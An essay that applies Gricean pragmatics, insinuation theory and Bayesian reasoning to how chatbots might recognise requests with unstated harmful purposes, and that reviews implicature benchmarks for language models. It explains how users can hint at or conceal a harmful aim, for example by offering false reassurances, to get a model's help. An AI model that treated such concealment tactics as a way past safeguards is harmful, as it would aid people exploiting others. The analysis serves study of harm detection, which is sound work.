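# Implied meaning and the detection of unstated harm by language models

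## What people mean without saying it

Pragmatics is the study of how context and speakers' intentions shape what an utterance conveys. People regularly mean more than their words do, and their listeners usually understand them anyway. For the companies that build AI chatbots this creates a difficulty. Chatbots answer strangers, their developers want them to turn down requests that would help someone do harm, and some people who want that kind of help never mention the harm. Consider this message from a user to a chatbot:

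> My aunt signs whatever I put in front of her. What wording makes a house transfer binding?

No word in the message is harmful. Relatives transfer houses to one another for ordinary reasons, and a textbook on property law would contain the answer to the second sentence. Yet many readers will suspect that the user plans to get the house by having the aunt sign a document she does not understand. If that is the plan, the message is a case of unstated harm, meaning that the request serves a harmful purpose without mentioning it.

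### What a speaker says and what a speaker means

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the classic account of the gap between words and meaning in lectures at Harvard in 1967. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) imagines two people discussing a mutual friend who works in a bank. One asks how the friend is getting on. The other replies that he is doing quite well, that he likes his colleagues, and that "he hasn't been to prison yet". With those last words, the speaker says only that the friend has not been to prison, but suggests something more, perhaps that he is the sort of person who would give in to temptation. Grice introduced the word "implicature" for something a speaker conveys without saying it and means the listener to work out.

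What someone says, in this sense, is close to the conventional meaning of their words. In the house example, the user said that the aunt signs whatever the user puts in front of her, and asked what wording makes a transfer binding. A reader who knew English but nothing about people or property would understand only about that much.

To explain why listeners infer more than a speaker says, Grice started from the idea that talk is cooperative and has a purpose, which may be as definite as settling a question or as loose as passing the time. He proposed that people expect one another to follow a Cooperative Principle, which is to contribute what the accepted purpose of the exchange requires at that stage. He placed four groups of maxims under this principle and matched each group with an example from practical life.

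- Quantity: give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more. If you are helping me mend a car and I need four screws, two are too few and six are too many.
- Quality: try to say what is true, which rules out saying what you believe false or have no adequate evidence for. If I need sugar for a cake, I do not expect salt.
- Relation: be relevant. While I am mixing the ingredients I do not expect a good book, or even an oven cloth, though the cloth may be welcome later.
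- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly. I expect a helper to show me what they are doing and to get on with it.

Speakers constantly break these maxims, and Grice distinguished several ways of doing it. A speaker can violate a maxim quietly, which may mislead the listener. A speaker can opt out openly ("my lips are sealed"). Two maxims can clash, as when someone who does not know a friend's exact address says that the friend lives somewhere in the South of France. A speaker can also flout a maxim, breaking it so blatantly that the listener looks for a reason. In Grice's example, a teacher writes a reference for a former student applying for a philosophy job, and reports only that the candidate has excellent English and attends tutorials regularly. The teacher must know more than that, and by writing so little conveys that the candidate is no good at philosophy.

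### Working out an implicature

*The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (Ruis, Khan and colleagues, 2022), a study of language models, opens with a short exchange. One person asks, "Did you leave fingerprints?" The other answers, "I wore gloves." People take this to mean "no", although the reply does not mention fingerprints.

According to Grice, a listener has five things to go on: the conventional meaning of the words, together with whatever they refer to; the Cooperative Principle and its maxims; the context; background knowledge; and the fact that both parties have all of this available and know or assume that they do. Fitted to the gloves, his general pattern of reasoning looks like this:

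1. The speaker has said that they wore gloves.
2. Taken literally, that does not answer a question about fingerprints.
3. There is no reason to think the speaker has stopped cooperating, so the remark ought to bear on the question.
4. Gloves keep fingers from leaving prints. The remark bears on the question if the speaker thinks they left none.
5. The speaker knows that the listener can see this, and has done nothing to stop the listener from thinking it.
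6. So the speaker intends the listener to think that the answer is "no", or is at least willing to allow it.

Hardly anyone works through such steps consciously. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Implicature*, recognising what a speaker means is usually automatic and effortless. Grice did not claim otherwise, but he counted a suggestion as a conversational implicature only if an argument of this kind could replace the intuition.

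The early steps are easy to apply to the house message. One sentence reports a habit of the aunt's and the next asks about legal wording. If the user is following the maxim of Relation, the habit must be relevant to the wording, and the obvious link is that the aunt will also sign the transfer without checking it. The last step is harder because the user may not intend the chatbot to reach that conclusion.

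Grice defined what a speaker means in terms of the speaker's intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Paul Grice* gives the example of a driver who flashes her headlights at an oncoming car at night. She intends the other driver to believe that his lights are off, to recognise that intention, and to treat it as part of his reason for believing her. The user with the aunt may have no such intentions, and may simply have typed the first relevant fact that came to mind. Elder (2024) makes the general point in *Pragmatic Inference* that the inferences an utterance makes available are unlikely to match, one for one, those the speaker wanted the listener to draw. A chatbot might therefore infer the user's purpose correctly whether it is hinted (the user wants the chatbot to recognise it), unmentioned (the user neither signals nor hides it) or concealed (the user wants the chatbot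 to miss it). Only a hinted purpose is an implicature in the strict sense.

### Generalised and particularised implicatures, and cancellation

Some implicatures, called particularised implicatures, depend heavily on the context. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and Barb declines by saying, "I have to work." Had Alan asked what she was doing that day, the same words would have conveyed that she was going to work, and nothing about a party. The remark about gloves also depends on context. In reply to "Weren't your hands cold?", "I wore gloves" has nothing to do with fingerprints. The same is true of the first sentence about the aunt. Said to the aunt's doctor, "My aunt signs whatever I put in front of her" would sound like worry about her state of mind.

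A generalised implicature is one that an expression normally carries whatever the context. "Some athletes smoke" ordinarily conveys that not all of them do, and a listener can infer this without knowing anything about the speaker. There are exceptions. In reply to "Do you know whether all athletes smoke?", the same sentence is more likely to convey that the speaker does not know about the rest. Still, the difference between generalised implicatures and those that depend on a particular context matters for judging what a machine has learned. A system could learn the link between "some" and "not all" from the words alone, because the two go together so often. It could not learn to connect an aunt's signing habits with fraud in this way, because no stock phrase links them.

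A speaker can cancel either type of implicature by adding something that withdraws or weakens it without contradicting what was said. "Some athletes smoke; indeed, all do" is consistent. If Barb had added, "But I might be able to leave early," she would no longer have declined. Context can also cancel an implicature, for instance when everyone present knows that the speaker is understating. Elder contrasts this with logical inference. If all sheep are mammals and Dolly is a sheep, then Dolly is a mammal, and no further information can undo that conclusion as long as the premises hold. Pragmatic inference relies on partial evidence, so new information can overturn it.

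The implication of the house message is easy to cancel in this way. Suppose the user adds: "She wants to give it to my sister, and her own solicitor will go through the papers with her first." This removes most of the suspicion without making anything in the original message false. But a chatbot usually can't check whether such an addition is true, and a dishonest user could supply it too.

### Presuppositions and indirect requests

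Two other ways of conveying something indirectly are easy to confuse with implicature. The first is presupposition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Presupposition* (2011) describes as information that speakers mark as taken for granted. Particular words and constructions trigger it. In "Sam has stopped smoking", the word "stopped" triggers the presupposition that Sam used to smoke. The standard test is whether the presupposition survives when the sentence becomes a negative ("Sam hasn't stopped smoking") or a question ("Has Sam stopped smoking?"), as it does here. A presupposition is also harder to cancel than an implicature. "Sam has stopped smoking, but Sam never smoked" sounds like a mistake, though a speaker can deny the presupposition when the trigger is negated, as in "Sam hasn't stopped smoking, because Sam never started."

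The house message presupposes that the user has an aunt and that some wording makes a house transfer binding, and both assumptions are harmless. By contrast, a user who asks "Can my aunt undo the transfer once she knows that I tricked her?" presupposes the trickery, because "knows that" marks it as a fact. A reader can recover the wrongdoing from that sentence alone, without guessing why the user is asking. The original message contains no phrase that presupposes wrongdoing.

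The second is the indirect request, in which a speaker makes a request through another speech act, such as a question or a remark. (A speech act is something a person does by speaking, such as asking, promising or warning.) Searle (1979), in *Indirect speech acts*, gives the example "I want you to do it", which states the speaker's wish but is primarily a request. An everyday example is "Can you pass the salt?" According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Speech Acts*, a speaker makes an indirect request only if they intend the listener to take it as one and the listener could feasibly detect that intention. Someone who remarks on the fine weather while privately wanting the salt has not requested it. Similarly, a person who asks a smoker "Do you intend to quit?" may reveal a hope that the smoker will quit without suggesting that they do so. Some philosophers doubt that indirect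 speech acts exist at all. In their view, the question about the salt only indicates what the speaker wants.

An indirect request implies what the speaker wants done, whereas unstated harm depends on why they want it. A chatbot might reasonably treat "What wording makes a house transfer binding?" as a request to draft the clause, even though it has the form of a question about law. It could interpret that request perfectly and still not know what the clause was for. People often do the same. Grice compared information to money, in that we often hand it over without knowing what the recipient will do with it.

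### Two weaknesses in Grice's account

Grice's theory has had a long line of critics, and two of their objections bear directly on messages like the one about the aunt.

Speakers are often not cooperative. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a prosecutor asks a man accused of robbing a bank if he was there when it happened. The man answers, "I took my mother to the hospital that day," implying that he was not and perhaps hoping to mislead the jury. This is an implicature even though nobody in court need presume that he is trying to help. Grice partly allowed for this. He noted that two people can cooperate in mending a car while each plans to drive off in it and leave the other stranded, because they need to share only the immediate aim. A user and a chatbot can likewise share the aim of getting a legal question answered even when the user has a further aim that the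 chatbot's developers would never want it to serve. But a listener who presumes cooperation has little protection against a speaker who exploits that presumption.

The second objection is that the step-by-step reasoning also supports conclusions that speakers don't usually intend. In the usual derivation, a speaker who says "Some athletes smoke" could have made the stronger claim that all athletes smoke, did not, and so must think it false. But "several athletes smoke" and "13% of all athletes smoke" are also stronger claims. The same reasoning would show that the speaker means to deny those too, and speakers rarely if ever do. The derivation looks convincing because we already know which conclusion is right.

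Relevance alone doesn't settle what the user means, which seems to me the more serious problem for anyone hoping to detect harm by applying the maxims. The aunt's habit is relevant if the user means to exploit it, but it is equally relevant if the user handles all of her paperwork and fears that a court will one day question her signature, or is afraid that another relative will take advantage of her first. If the sinister reading still looks likelier, that is because of background knowledge about how people cheat trusting relatives and what a worried nephew or niece would have asked instead. Grice listed background knowledge among the listener's resources, but he gave no method for weighing it. He also admitted that he found the questions behind "be relevant", the maxim the house example depends on, exceedingly difficult.

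### Language models and refusals

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers usually turn one into a chatbot in stages. They first train a base model only to predict text, using a very large collection of it. Given the house message, a base model might well continue it as if it were a post on a legal forum, adding more details about the aunt, because it has not yet been trained to reply. Instruction tuning is further training on examples of instructions and good responses. Preference optimisation is further training that makes preferred responses more likely than rejected ones, where the preferences may come from human raters or from another model. These later stages can affect how a model interprets a message as well as the tone of its reply. In tests on models that are now long outdated, Ruis and colleagues found that one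 form of instruction tuning was associated with much better performance on implicatures like the one about the gloves.

Developers also use the later stages to teach refusals, which are replies in which the model declines to do some or all of what the user asked. A model can use the wording of an openly harmful request to recognize the harm, but the two sentences in the house message are each harmless, so it would have to infer any harm from their appearing together.

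It is unclear whether a model must understand implied meaning to recognise unstated harm, and whether that understanding is enough. "Understand" here means drawing the conclusions that a competent listener would draw, whatever the internal process. A model might refuse the house message because its training associated trusting relatives and property documents with fraud, without connecting this user's two sentences. It would then probably also refuse the user whose aunt has her own solicitor. Understanding may also not be enough, since a model could work out exactly what the user was planning and supply the wording anyway.

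## When a hidden purpose can be inferred from what is said

How far a model needs to understand implied meaning depends on whether the user is hinting at a purpose or concealing it. A hinted purpose is an implicature, but a concealed one cannot be, because the user wants the model to miss it. A model that detects a concealed purpose has inferred something the user did not communicate.

Two variants of the house message show the difference. In the first, the user adds, "Ideally nothing that would make her stop and ask questions, if you follow me." This user is inviting the chatbot to work out the plan so that it will draft something suitably opaque. In the second, a user with the same plan leaves the aunt out and asks only what wording makes a house transfer binding, or mentions her and falsely claims that her solicitor will check the papers. This user gains nothing if the chatbot works out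 the plan. The original message lies somewhere between the two if its author mentioned the aunt's habit without thinking about what it revealed.

Tests of pragmatic ability can blur this difference. Hu, Floyd and colleagues (2022), in *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models*, used multiple-choice questions about short stories. In one story, a woman points to a full rubbish bag as her husband, Nate, is leaving, and asks whether he is going out. She wants him to realise that she is asking him to take the bag. In another, Henry switches off the television and picks up a textbook shortly before his mother comes in. She asks what he has been doing, and he answers, "Reading." The correct explanation is that he does not want to get into trouble for not studying. But readers know about the television only because the story mentions it, while his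 mother only sees the textbook and hears his answer. A chatbot is usually in her position, so a model that explains Henry's answer correctly in the test might still have believed him in her place.

### Intended, keyhole and adversarial plan recognition

AI researchers met the same problem decades ago in work on plan recognition, the task of inferring an agent's goals from its actions. Much of the early work aimed at being helpful. *Beyond question answering* (Cohen, Perrault and Allen, 1982) starts from the fact that people expect a question-answering system to respond to goals they have not stated. For example, a traveller who asks when the Leeds train leaves would want to know if it isn't running today.

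Researchers distinguish three kinds of plan recognition. In intended recognition, the agent acts so that the observer will work out the plan, as Nate's wife does. In keyhole recognition, the agent takes no account of the observer, like someone seen through a keyhole. In adversarial recognition, the agent tries to keep the observer from working out the plan. Hinted, unmentioned and concealed purposes match these three kinds fairly well, in that order. The match is loosest for unmentioned purposes, because the user hasn't shaped the message to reveal or hide the reason for asking but does know that the chatbot will read it.

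Most early plan recognisers were built on the assumption that they could observe everything the agent did. Geib and Goldman (2001), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition for Hostile Agents*, dropped that assumption. In their example, a hacker who wants to steal data must scan the computer for weaknesses, break in, gain full control, copy the data and clean up the traces. An observer who sees the hacker gain full control can infer the earlier break-in even if nobody noticed it. The observer can also infer an unseen action from its effects, for example by concluding from missing event logs that the hacker deleted them.

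Geib and Goldman gave their program two observations, a break-in and some deleted logs, and allowed for up to three unobserved actions. The program found nine sequences of actions that fit the observations. It rated theft and vandalism as equally likely goals for the hacker, and either one combined with a further goal as much less likely.

A user who hides a motive is in a similar position to the hacker, because they must still ask for whatever the plan requires. For example, a user might ask about binding wording, then whether the land registry writes to the previous owner after a transfer, and then how long relatives have to object. Each question is ordinary, but together they fit a plan to take a house quietly, and a reader could notice this without working out any implicatures. A family lawyer might also ask the same questions for legitimate work.

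The analogy does not hold when observations may be false. Geib and Goldman assumed that every observation was true, though they acknowledged that an observer facing hostile agents has to question that assumption. For example, a report of troops massing somewhere may be part of the enemy's plan. Nearly all of a chatbot's information about a user's circumstances comes from the user, so a dishonest user can invent evidence as well as withhold it.

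*Eliminating deceptions and mistaken belief to infer conversational implicature* describes an early attempt to handle this by computer. It defines deception and mistaken belief so that a program can set such cases aside before looking for implicatures. According to the paper, the definition of deception works only for the simplest dialogues. A speaker may, for example, establish a falsehood early so that a later deception looks reasonable. A user who mentions the aunt's solicitor in the first message and asks for the wording in the fifth could be doing this.

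### Why speakers hint

People with a harmful purpose sometimes hint at it, even though stating it would get more precise help and hiding it would be safer. In *The logic of indirect speech*, Pinker, Nowak and Lee (2008) explain hinting with the example of a driver whom a police officer has stopped for running a red light. The driver, who does not know whether the officer is corrupt, could say nothing, offer the officer $50 outright, or remark that "maybe the best thing would be to take care of it here".

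| The driver | Corrupt officer | Honest officer |
|---|---|---|
| says nothing | ticket | ticket |
| offers a bribe outright | goes free for the price of the bribe | arrest for bribery |
| hints at a bribe | goes free for the price of the bribe | ticket |

Some invented figures show how much a hint can save the driver. Suppose a ticket costs $200, a bribe $50 and an arrest $5,000, and half of all officers are honest. Silence costs the driver $200. An open offer costs $2,525 on average because it leads to arrest half the time, while a hint costs $125 on average.

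Hinting is the driver's best choice only if honest and corrupt officers react differently to the hint. Pinker and colleagues treat directness as a scale and consider how likely an officer is to act on a remark at each point. If that likelihood rises in a straight line, and identically for both types of officer, hinting is never best. The driver should keep quiet when the share of honest officers is above a threshold, and openly offer a bribe when it is below. The threshold is (ticket − bribe) / (arrest − bribe), or about 3% with the figures above. Hinting is best when a remark can be direct enough for a corrupt officer to accept but too indirect for an honest officer to make an arrest.

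In Pinker and colleagues' account, the two officers' thresholds can differ even if both interpret the remark in the same way. The honest officer would have to prove bribery in court, and some honest drivers make similar remarks innocently. Arresting one of them could lead to a claim for false arrest. Two listeners can therefore understand a hint equally well and respond in opposite ways, so a chatbot that understands its users may still not refuse the dangerous ones.

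Users who hint to chatbots have some of the same reasons as the driver. Lee and Pinker (2010), in *Rationales for Indirect Speech*, describe a strategic speaker who wants deniability because they do not know whether the hearer is cooperative or antagonistic. A user often cannot tell how a chatbot will react, either. If the chatbot goes along with the hint, the user gets help that fits the plan. If it objects, the user can claim to have meant something innocent. Pinker and colleagues also describe a driver who starts with the weather and gradually becomes more direct while watching the officer's reaction. A user can do this with a chatbot over several messages.

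Chatbot users have less incentive to hide their purpose, though, because an outright request usually risks a refusal rather than an arrest, and they can start again in a new conversation.

An honest officer can also turn the driver down by ignoring the hint and writing the ticket. But a chatbot that ignores the hint about the aunt and answers the literal question still gives the user the wording.

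### What a speaker can deny

Pinker and colleagues answer the objection that many hints fool nobody by arguing that a denial needs only to be possible. People treat an open statement as certain and a hint as slightly less than certain, however obvious it is. In their example, Harry invites Sally to come up and see his etchings, and she declines. Both know what he was suggesting, but Sally can still wonder whether Harry thinks she missed it, and Harry can wonder whether she thinks he failed to notice the rebuff. That uncertainty lets them carry on as friends.

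A user has no friendship with a chatbot to protect, so this part of the theory applies less well to chatbots than the part about penalties. Pinker and colleagues suggest that people speak as if to an audience beyond the listener, because an eavesdropper can interpret an open statement without knowing the context. That element may still apply, since a chatbot user may have good reason to think about who could read the conversation later.

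Camp's *Just saying, just kidding* explains how denying an insinuation can work even when everyone has understood it. In an insinuation, a speaker says something innocuous to convey a riskier message. Camp cites a 1926 newspaper report about bank robbers in Detroit who asked a cashier about his children and whether it wouldn't be a pity if something happened to the family. To recognize the threat, the cashier needed certain assumptions, including about who was asking and why. A speaker who denies the threat pretends that other assumptions applied, under which the same words would have been small talk. Everyone may know that this is a pretence and still find it hard to prove, because the real assumptions were specific to that conversation and nobody stated them.

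Camp and the philosopher Elizabeth Fricker disagree about when such denials work. Fricker (2012), in *Stating and Insinuating*, argues that speakers take full responsibility only for what they explicitly state. Camp quotes her as saying that nobody can pin an insinuation on a speaker, who can always lie about their private intentions and not be refuted. Camp replies that a denial works only while some other interpretation is reasonable, given the words, the conversation so far and assumptions the hearer could plausibly have made. If every reasonable interpretation includes the objectionable message, the speaker is answerable for it, whatever they claim to have intended.

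Camp's standard is more useful for chatbots, because they can consider what a reasonable reader would conclude but cannot inspect a user's intentions. The user who wanted "nothing that would make her stop and ask questions" can still say that the aunt is anxious and that legal language upsets her. If the user had written that the aunt would think she was signing a council tax form, the request would have no harmless interpretation.

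A speaker cancels an implicature to head off a conclusion they never wanted the listener to draw. They can use the same words to deny an insinuation, which means disowning a conclusion the listener drew correctly. When a chatbot declines to help and the user answers, "I didn't mean it like that, she has her own solicitor", the chatbot can't tell from those words alone whether the user is cancelling an implicature or denying an insinuation.

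The bribe also blurs the line between hinted and concealed purposes, because the driver wants a corrupt officer to recognise the offer but would be content for an honest one to miss it. Some philosophers hold that insinuation is covert, because the speaker would never admit to the intention behind it, and so is not communication in Grice's sense. Camp instead treats the unstated message as something the speaker means. In practice, the same remark can hint at its purpose to one listener and hide it from another, and a user who does not know how a chatbot will react may intend both.

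### Weighing the possible purposes

Interpreting a remark means asking who would say such a thing and why. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, supplies the method of weighing background knowledge that Grice lacked:

> P(purpose | words) is proportional to P(words | purpose) × P(purpose)

The term on the left, called the posterior, is the probability that the speaker has a given purpose after the listener has heard the words. It depends on how likely someone with that purpose would be to say those words, and on the prior, which is the probability of that purpose before the listener heard them.

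The Rational Speech Acts framework, which Frank and Goodman introduced in 2012, builds a theory of pragmatics on this rule. Its listener reasons about a speaker who is in turn choosing words with a listener in mind. *Strategic Dialogue Assessment* (2025) gives the usual formula for that speaker, where *u* is an utterance and *s* is the state of the world the speaker wants to convey:

> P(u | s) is proportional to exp( α × [ log P(s | literal meaning of u) − C(u) ] )

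The speaker favours utterances that would make a literal-minded listener think the true state probable, and avoids those with a high cost C(u), such as long ones. The number α sets how strongly the speaker prefers the better options.

The inference from "some" to "not all" illustrates the formula. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that all athletes smoke and that only some do. "Some athletes smoke" is literally true in both cases, so a literal-minded listener would stay at 50%. Set α to 1 and ignore costs. If all athletes smoke, the speaker says "all" twice as often as "some", because a literal-minded listener would assign the truth a probability of 1 after hearing "all" but only ½ after hearing "some". If only some smoke, the speaker always says "some". The probability of hearing "some" is therefore ⅓ in the first case and 1 in the second, so a listener who hears it concludes with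 75% confidence that not all athletes smoke. Raising α to 2 increases that to 83%. Further evidence can change the listener's confidence.

Now apply Bayes' rule to the aunt. The figures are invented. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 people who ask what wording makes a house transfer binding plan to exploit a relative. Half of these exploiters mention that the relative signs whatever they put in front of her. So do 0.5% of the other askers, who may be worried about her or may handle all her paperwork. Suppose also that some people who make the remark go on to say that her own solicitor will check the papers, and that 20% of the honest ones do this but only 2% of the exploiters. Out of 100,000 askers, this gives:

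| What the user writes | Exploiters | Others | Share who are exploiters |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question, with or without more | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
| The question and the remark about signing | 50 | about 500 | about 9% |
| The same, plus the reassurance | 1 | about 100 | about 1% |
| The same, once 20% of exploiters give the reassurance too | 10 | about 100 | about 9% |

The remark makes exploitation about ninety times as probable, yet about ten out of eleven people who make it are honest. A reader who feels sure that the user is an exploiter has probably noticed how well the remark fits an exploiter but forgotten how few askers are exploiters. The reassurance reduces the probability of exploitation from about 9% to 1% because honest askers are ten times as likely to give it. Its absence has much less effect, raising the probability to about 11%.

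Exploiters can undo this by learning what to say. Once they offer the reassurance as often as honest people do, it carries no information and the posterior stays at 9%. If they offered it more often, it would count against them. For this reason, Lisý, Píbil and colleagues argue that an observer should treat detecting an evasive agent as a game, in which each side chooses its moves with the other's in mind. Their method beat several simple alternatives in an artificial task modelled on network security. Exploiters of a chatbot will likewise adopt any claim that reliably gets an answer, unless making it puts them at a disadvantage or someone can check whether it is true.

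### Objections to the calculation

One objection is that the Rational Speech Acts framework assumes a speaker who wants to be understood. According to *A Cognitively Grounded Bayesian Framework for Misinformation Susceptibility* (2026), Goodman and Stuhlmüller, who developed the framework, called this its most limiting idealisation in 2013. The paper's own framework addresses this by letting the listener consider whether the speaker is honest or deceptive.

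Bayes' rule applies whether or not the speaker is cooperating. It requires only the rate at which each kind of speaker says the words, which the calculation about the aunt took as given. A theorist who has to derive those rates must consider whether the speaker is cooperating, because a helpful speaker picks words that reveal the truth, while a deceiver picks words that an honest person would use.

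A more practical difficulty is that nobody knows the prior. If 1 in 100 askers were exploiters, the remark about the aunt would raise the posterior to about 50%. If 1 in 10,000 were, it would be about 1%. People who design systems to catch hostile plans often face very low priors. *Detecting and tracking hostile plans in the Hats world*, for instance, concerns a virtual world in which hostile agents operate covertly among a large population of harmless ones. A chatbot with a very large public faces a similar situation. The prior probably also differs between a general assistant and a service for law firms.

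Weighing the possible purposes also requires listing them first. The table puts all the honest askers in one column, although they include worried nephews, carers, law students and novelists. Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026), in *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression*, note that researchers usually write out the alternative interpretations by hand, which does not work for open-ended conversation. They had language models propose the alternatives and built the results into explicit step-by-step models of interpretation. The language models were good at proposing alternatives, but they assessed them better with intuitive judgements than with the measures that linguistic theory calls for. This suggests that a language model may find it easier to list the innocent reasons for a question than to assign them defensible numbers.

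Even without reliable numbers, the calculation shows that a remark is evidence of a purpose only to the extent that people with that purpose make it more often than other people do. A listener therefore needs evidence about how often each group makes the remark, which analysing the sentence cannot provide.

### From knowing about harm to responding

A chatbot that handles the house message well has to do four things, and can fail at any of them.

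To infer a harmful purpose behind an act, a model must know that the act can do harm. Some people, for example, lose their homes by signing papers that a trusted relative gives them. A model that did not know this would not consider a sinister interpretation, however skilled it was at conversation.

It must infer the purpose, or at least how likely the various purposes are.

The model must then judge the purpose it has inferred. A hidden purpose may be kind, as when someone planning a surprise party asks how to keep a friend out of the house until eight o'clock. If the purpose is bad, the model must weigh how bad it is and how likely. Refusing everyone who sends the message about the aunt would turn away ten honest people for each exploiter, which is worthwhile only if a mistaken answer does more than ten times as much damage as a mistaken refusal. Losing a house is far more than ten times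 worse than having to ask a solicitor. But an exploiter could find the wording in a textbook, so refusing may prevent only a small part of that loss.

The model has options besides answering or refusing. It could explain that courts can set aside a transfer when a relative has abused the owner's trust, and recommend that the aunt consult her own lawyer. A worried nephew would find this more useful than a clause with no explanation. It would help an exploiter less, though they would learn what a court might look at.

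Keeping these steps apart makes it easier to see what an experiment measures. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) pairs the same question with different motives. For example, the question of how to make fire without matches comes either from a user preparing for a camping trip or from one who is planning a crime in a remote area and wants to be able to burn the evidence. Since the wording is the same, it cannot favour either motive. The scenario supplies the motive, so nobody has to infer it, and only the judgement and the response remain. A model could do very well with stated motives and still miss unstated ones in ordinary requests. A refusal also doesn't show that all four steps went well. A model that refuses everything about houses and aunts will refuse every exploiter who mentions both, so how readily a model refuses (its response criterion) is separate from how well its refusals pick out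 the harmful requests (its discriminability).

### Whether understanding is a precondition

The claim that pragmatic understanding is a precondition for recognising harm could mean that a model needs it to recognise harm or, more loosely, that a model which has it will recognise harm. The truth of these readings depends on whether the purpose is hinted at, unmentioned or concealed.

Recognising a hinted purpose requires understanding almost by definition, because recognising a hint means working out an implicature. A model that refuses the right message only because it associates relatives and property with fraud has avoided the harm without recognising the hint. Understanding is not sufficient for a good response, since the corrupt officer understands the driver's hint and takes the money.

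An unmentioned purpose involves no implicature, so strictly pragmatic skill has nothing to recover. The skill still helps, because a listener who asks why the user brought up the aunt's signing habits will notice a clue that a more literal listener would miss. But a chatbot could draw the same conclusion without any statement to interpret, for example if the user uploaded a folder of blank forms that the aunt had already signed. Skill at interpretation is not sufficient either, because the conclusion also depends on how common exploitation is. A listener who understood the message perfectly but badly overestimated the number of exploiters would suspect nearly everyone who sent it.

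Ordinary interpretation can make a concealed purpose harder to detect. A listener who presumes that the speaker is cooperating will take the sentence about the solicitor as a helpful clarification and relax. To resist that reassurance, the listener has to ask how often a dishonest person would say the same thing, which requires knowing how deceivers behave. That knowledge helps when the purpose is imperfectly hidden, for instance when a later question doesn't fit the story the user told earlier.

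When someone with a hidden purpose says only what an honest person would say, no listener can detect that purpose from the conversation alone, however well it understands English or people. In the invented example, half of the exploiters never mention the aunt's habits. They ask the same bare question as some 99,400 honest people, and make up about 1 in 2,000 of those who ask it. To stop them, a developer would need evidence from outside the conversation or would have to limit what the chatbot tells everyone.

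## Implicature tests across model sizes and training stages

A model must work out implicatures to recognise a hinted purpose. Researchers have mostly tested this ability with harmless exchanges between two people, and their results help show whether it comes from pretraining, the stage that produces a base model, or from later stages, in which developers also teach refusals. If it comes from pretraining, a model can already interpret hints before developers teach it how to respond to them.

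### Indirect answers that mean yes or no

The study by Ruis and colleagues, which opens with the exchange about gloves, tested models that are now only of historical interest, but later researchers have kept reusing its materials. Ruis and colleagues took 600 exchanges from a public collection. In each, one person asks a question and the other gives an indirect reply that amounts to "yes" or "no". They turned each exchange into two sentences that differ only in their last word. For example, one sentence reports that Esther invited Juan to her party, that he replied "I have to work", and that this means no. The other ends in "yes".

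A language model assigns a probability to any piece of text, and a model passed an item if it gave the sensible sentence the higher probability. This standard is lenient because a model that gave "no" a 2% chance of coming next and "yes" a 1% chance would pass an item whose correct answer was "no", even though it would probably have written something else. Random guessing would score 50%. OpenAI did not reveal these probabilities for ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the researchers scored the answers those two models wrote. Because wording can affect a model's score, the researchers put each exchange into six templates, three in ordinary prose and three with labels such as "question" and "response", and averaged the results.

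Twenty native English speakers also took the test, with five people answering each item, and averaged 86.2%. On 30 items, at most one of the five agreed with the answer key, and the key was wrong on 18 of those items. According to the key, for instance, someone who answers "Are you busy?" with "I'm drowning in work" is not busy. With these errors, even a perfect reader would score only about 97%.

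| Model | Instruction tuning | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | none (base model) | 57.7% | 68.7% |
| Cohere, 52 billion | none (base model) | 58.5% | 65.1% |
| Flan-T5, 11 billion | one instruction per dataset | 60.8% | 61.7% |
| Cohere-command, 52 billion | one instruction per example | 60.2% | 75.4% |
| text-davinci-001, size undisclosed | one instruction per example | 72.3% | 74.5% |
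| GPT-4, size undisclosed | one instruction per example | 81.8% | 82.0% |
| People | | 86.2% | |

(Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is the usual measure of its size.)

Without examples in the prompt, the best base model of each type scored between 51% and 61%. Models tuned on data with a separate instruction for each example did much better. Tuning with a single instruction for a whole dataset helped little. Scores also rose with size in one instruction-tuned series from OpenAI, whose four models scored 56.5%, 64.5%, 69.0% and 72.3%, from smallest to largest.

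The most informative comparison was between two Cohere models, because the tuned model was the base model after further training. At 52 billion parameters, their scores were less than two points apart without examples but ten points apart with five. To check whether the examples had taught the tuned model how implicature works, Ruis and colleagues replaced the answers in them with random ones. The tuned model still scored 73.5%, so it had apparently needed to learn only that it should answer "yes" or "no", and the test without examples had underestimated its ability. The base model's score fell from 65.1% to 60.5% with random answers.

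A score of this type, like a refusal rate, can hide how well a model tells the cases apart. A model that always favours "yes" will score about 50%, even if it favours "yes" less strongly when the right answer is "no".

In the detailed results, the scores of two versions of BlenderBot, a model for casual conversation, added up to 100% on almost every kind of item. That would happen if one version always favoured "yes" and the other "no". The higher-scoring version got 76% on the 47 generalised implicatures, such as answering "Some" to "You know all these people?". GPT-3's 71% on those items is therefore no evidence that it understood "some".

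The 94 particularised implicatures are a better test, because always giving the same answer earns at most about 55%. They are also more like the house message. Without examples, GPT-3 scored 53% on them, GPT-4 72% and people 83%. On the generalised implicatures, GPT-4 was only about two points behind people. GPT-4 scored 63% when it saw only the reply and 49% when it saw only the question, which suggests that it was usually connecting the two.

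The study's main weakness is that nobody outside the companies knew how they had trained their best models. The gap between Cohere's two models must come from the later training, but Cohere had not disclosed what that training contained. Ruis and colleagues acknowledged this but were still fairly confident that instructions written for individual examples made the difference, because the successful models came from two companies and probably had little else in common. Their results more firmly support the weaker conclusion that something the companies did after pretraining helped.

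### Choosing among several interpretations

Hu and colleagues, who wrote up the stories about Nate's rubbish bag and Henry's textbook, gave models two to five answers to choose from for each question, so they could see what kinds of mistakes a model made as well as how often it made them. In one story, Leslie asks Jane about the man she was with last night, and Jane replies that the latte is unbelievable. The right answer is that Jane does not want to discuss the man. The literal answer is that she thinks it is the best latte in town. Another wrong answer, that the man makes unbelievable lattes, only combines elements of the story.

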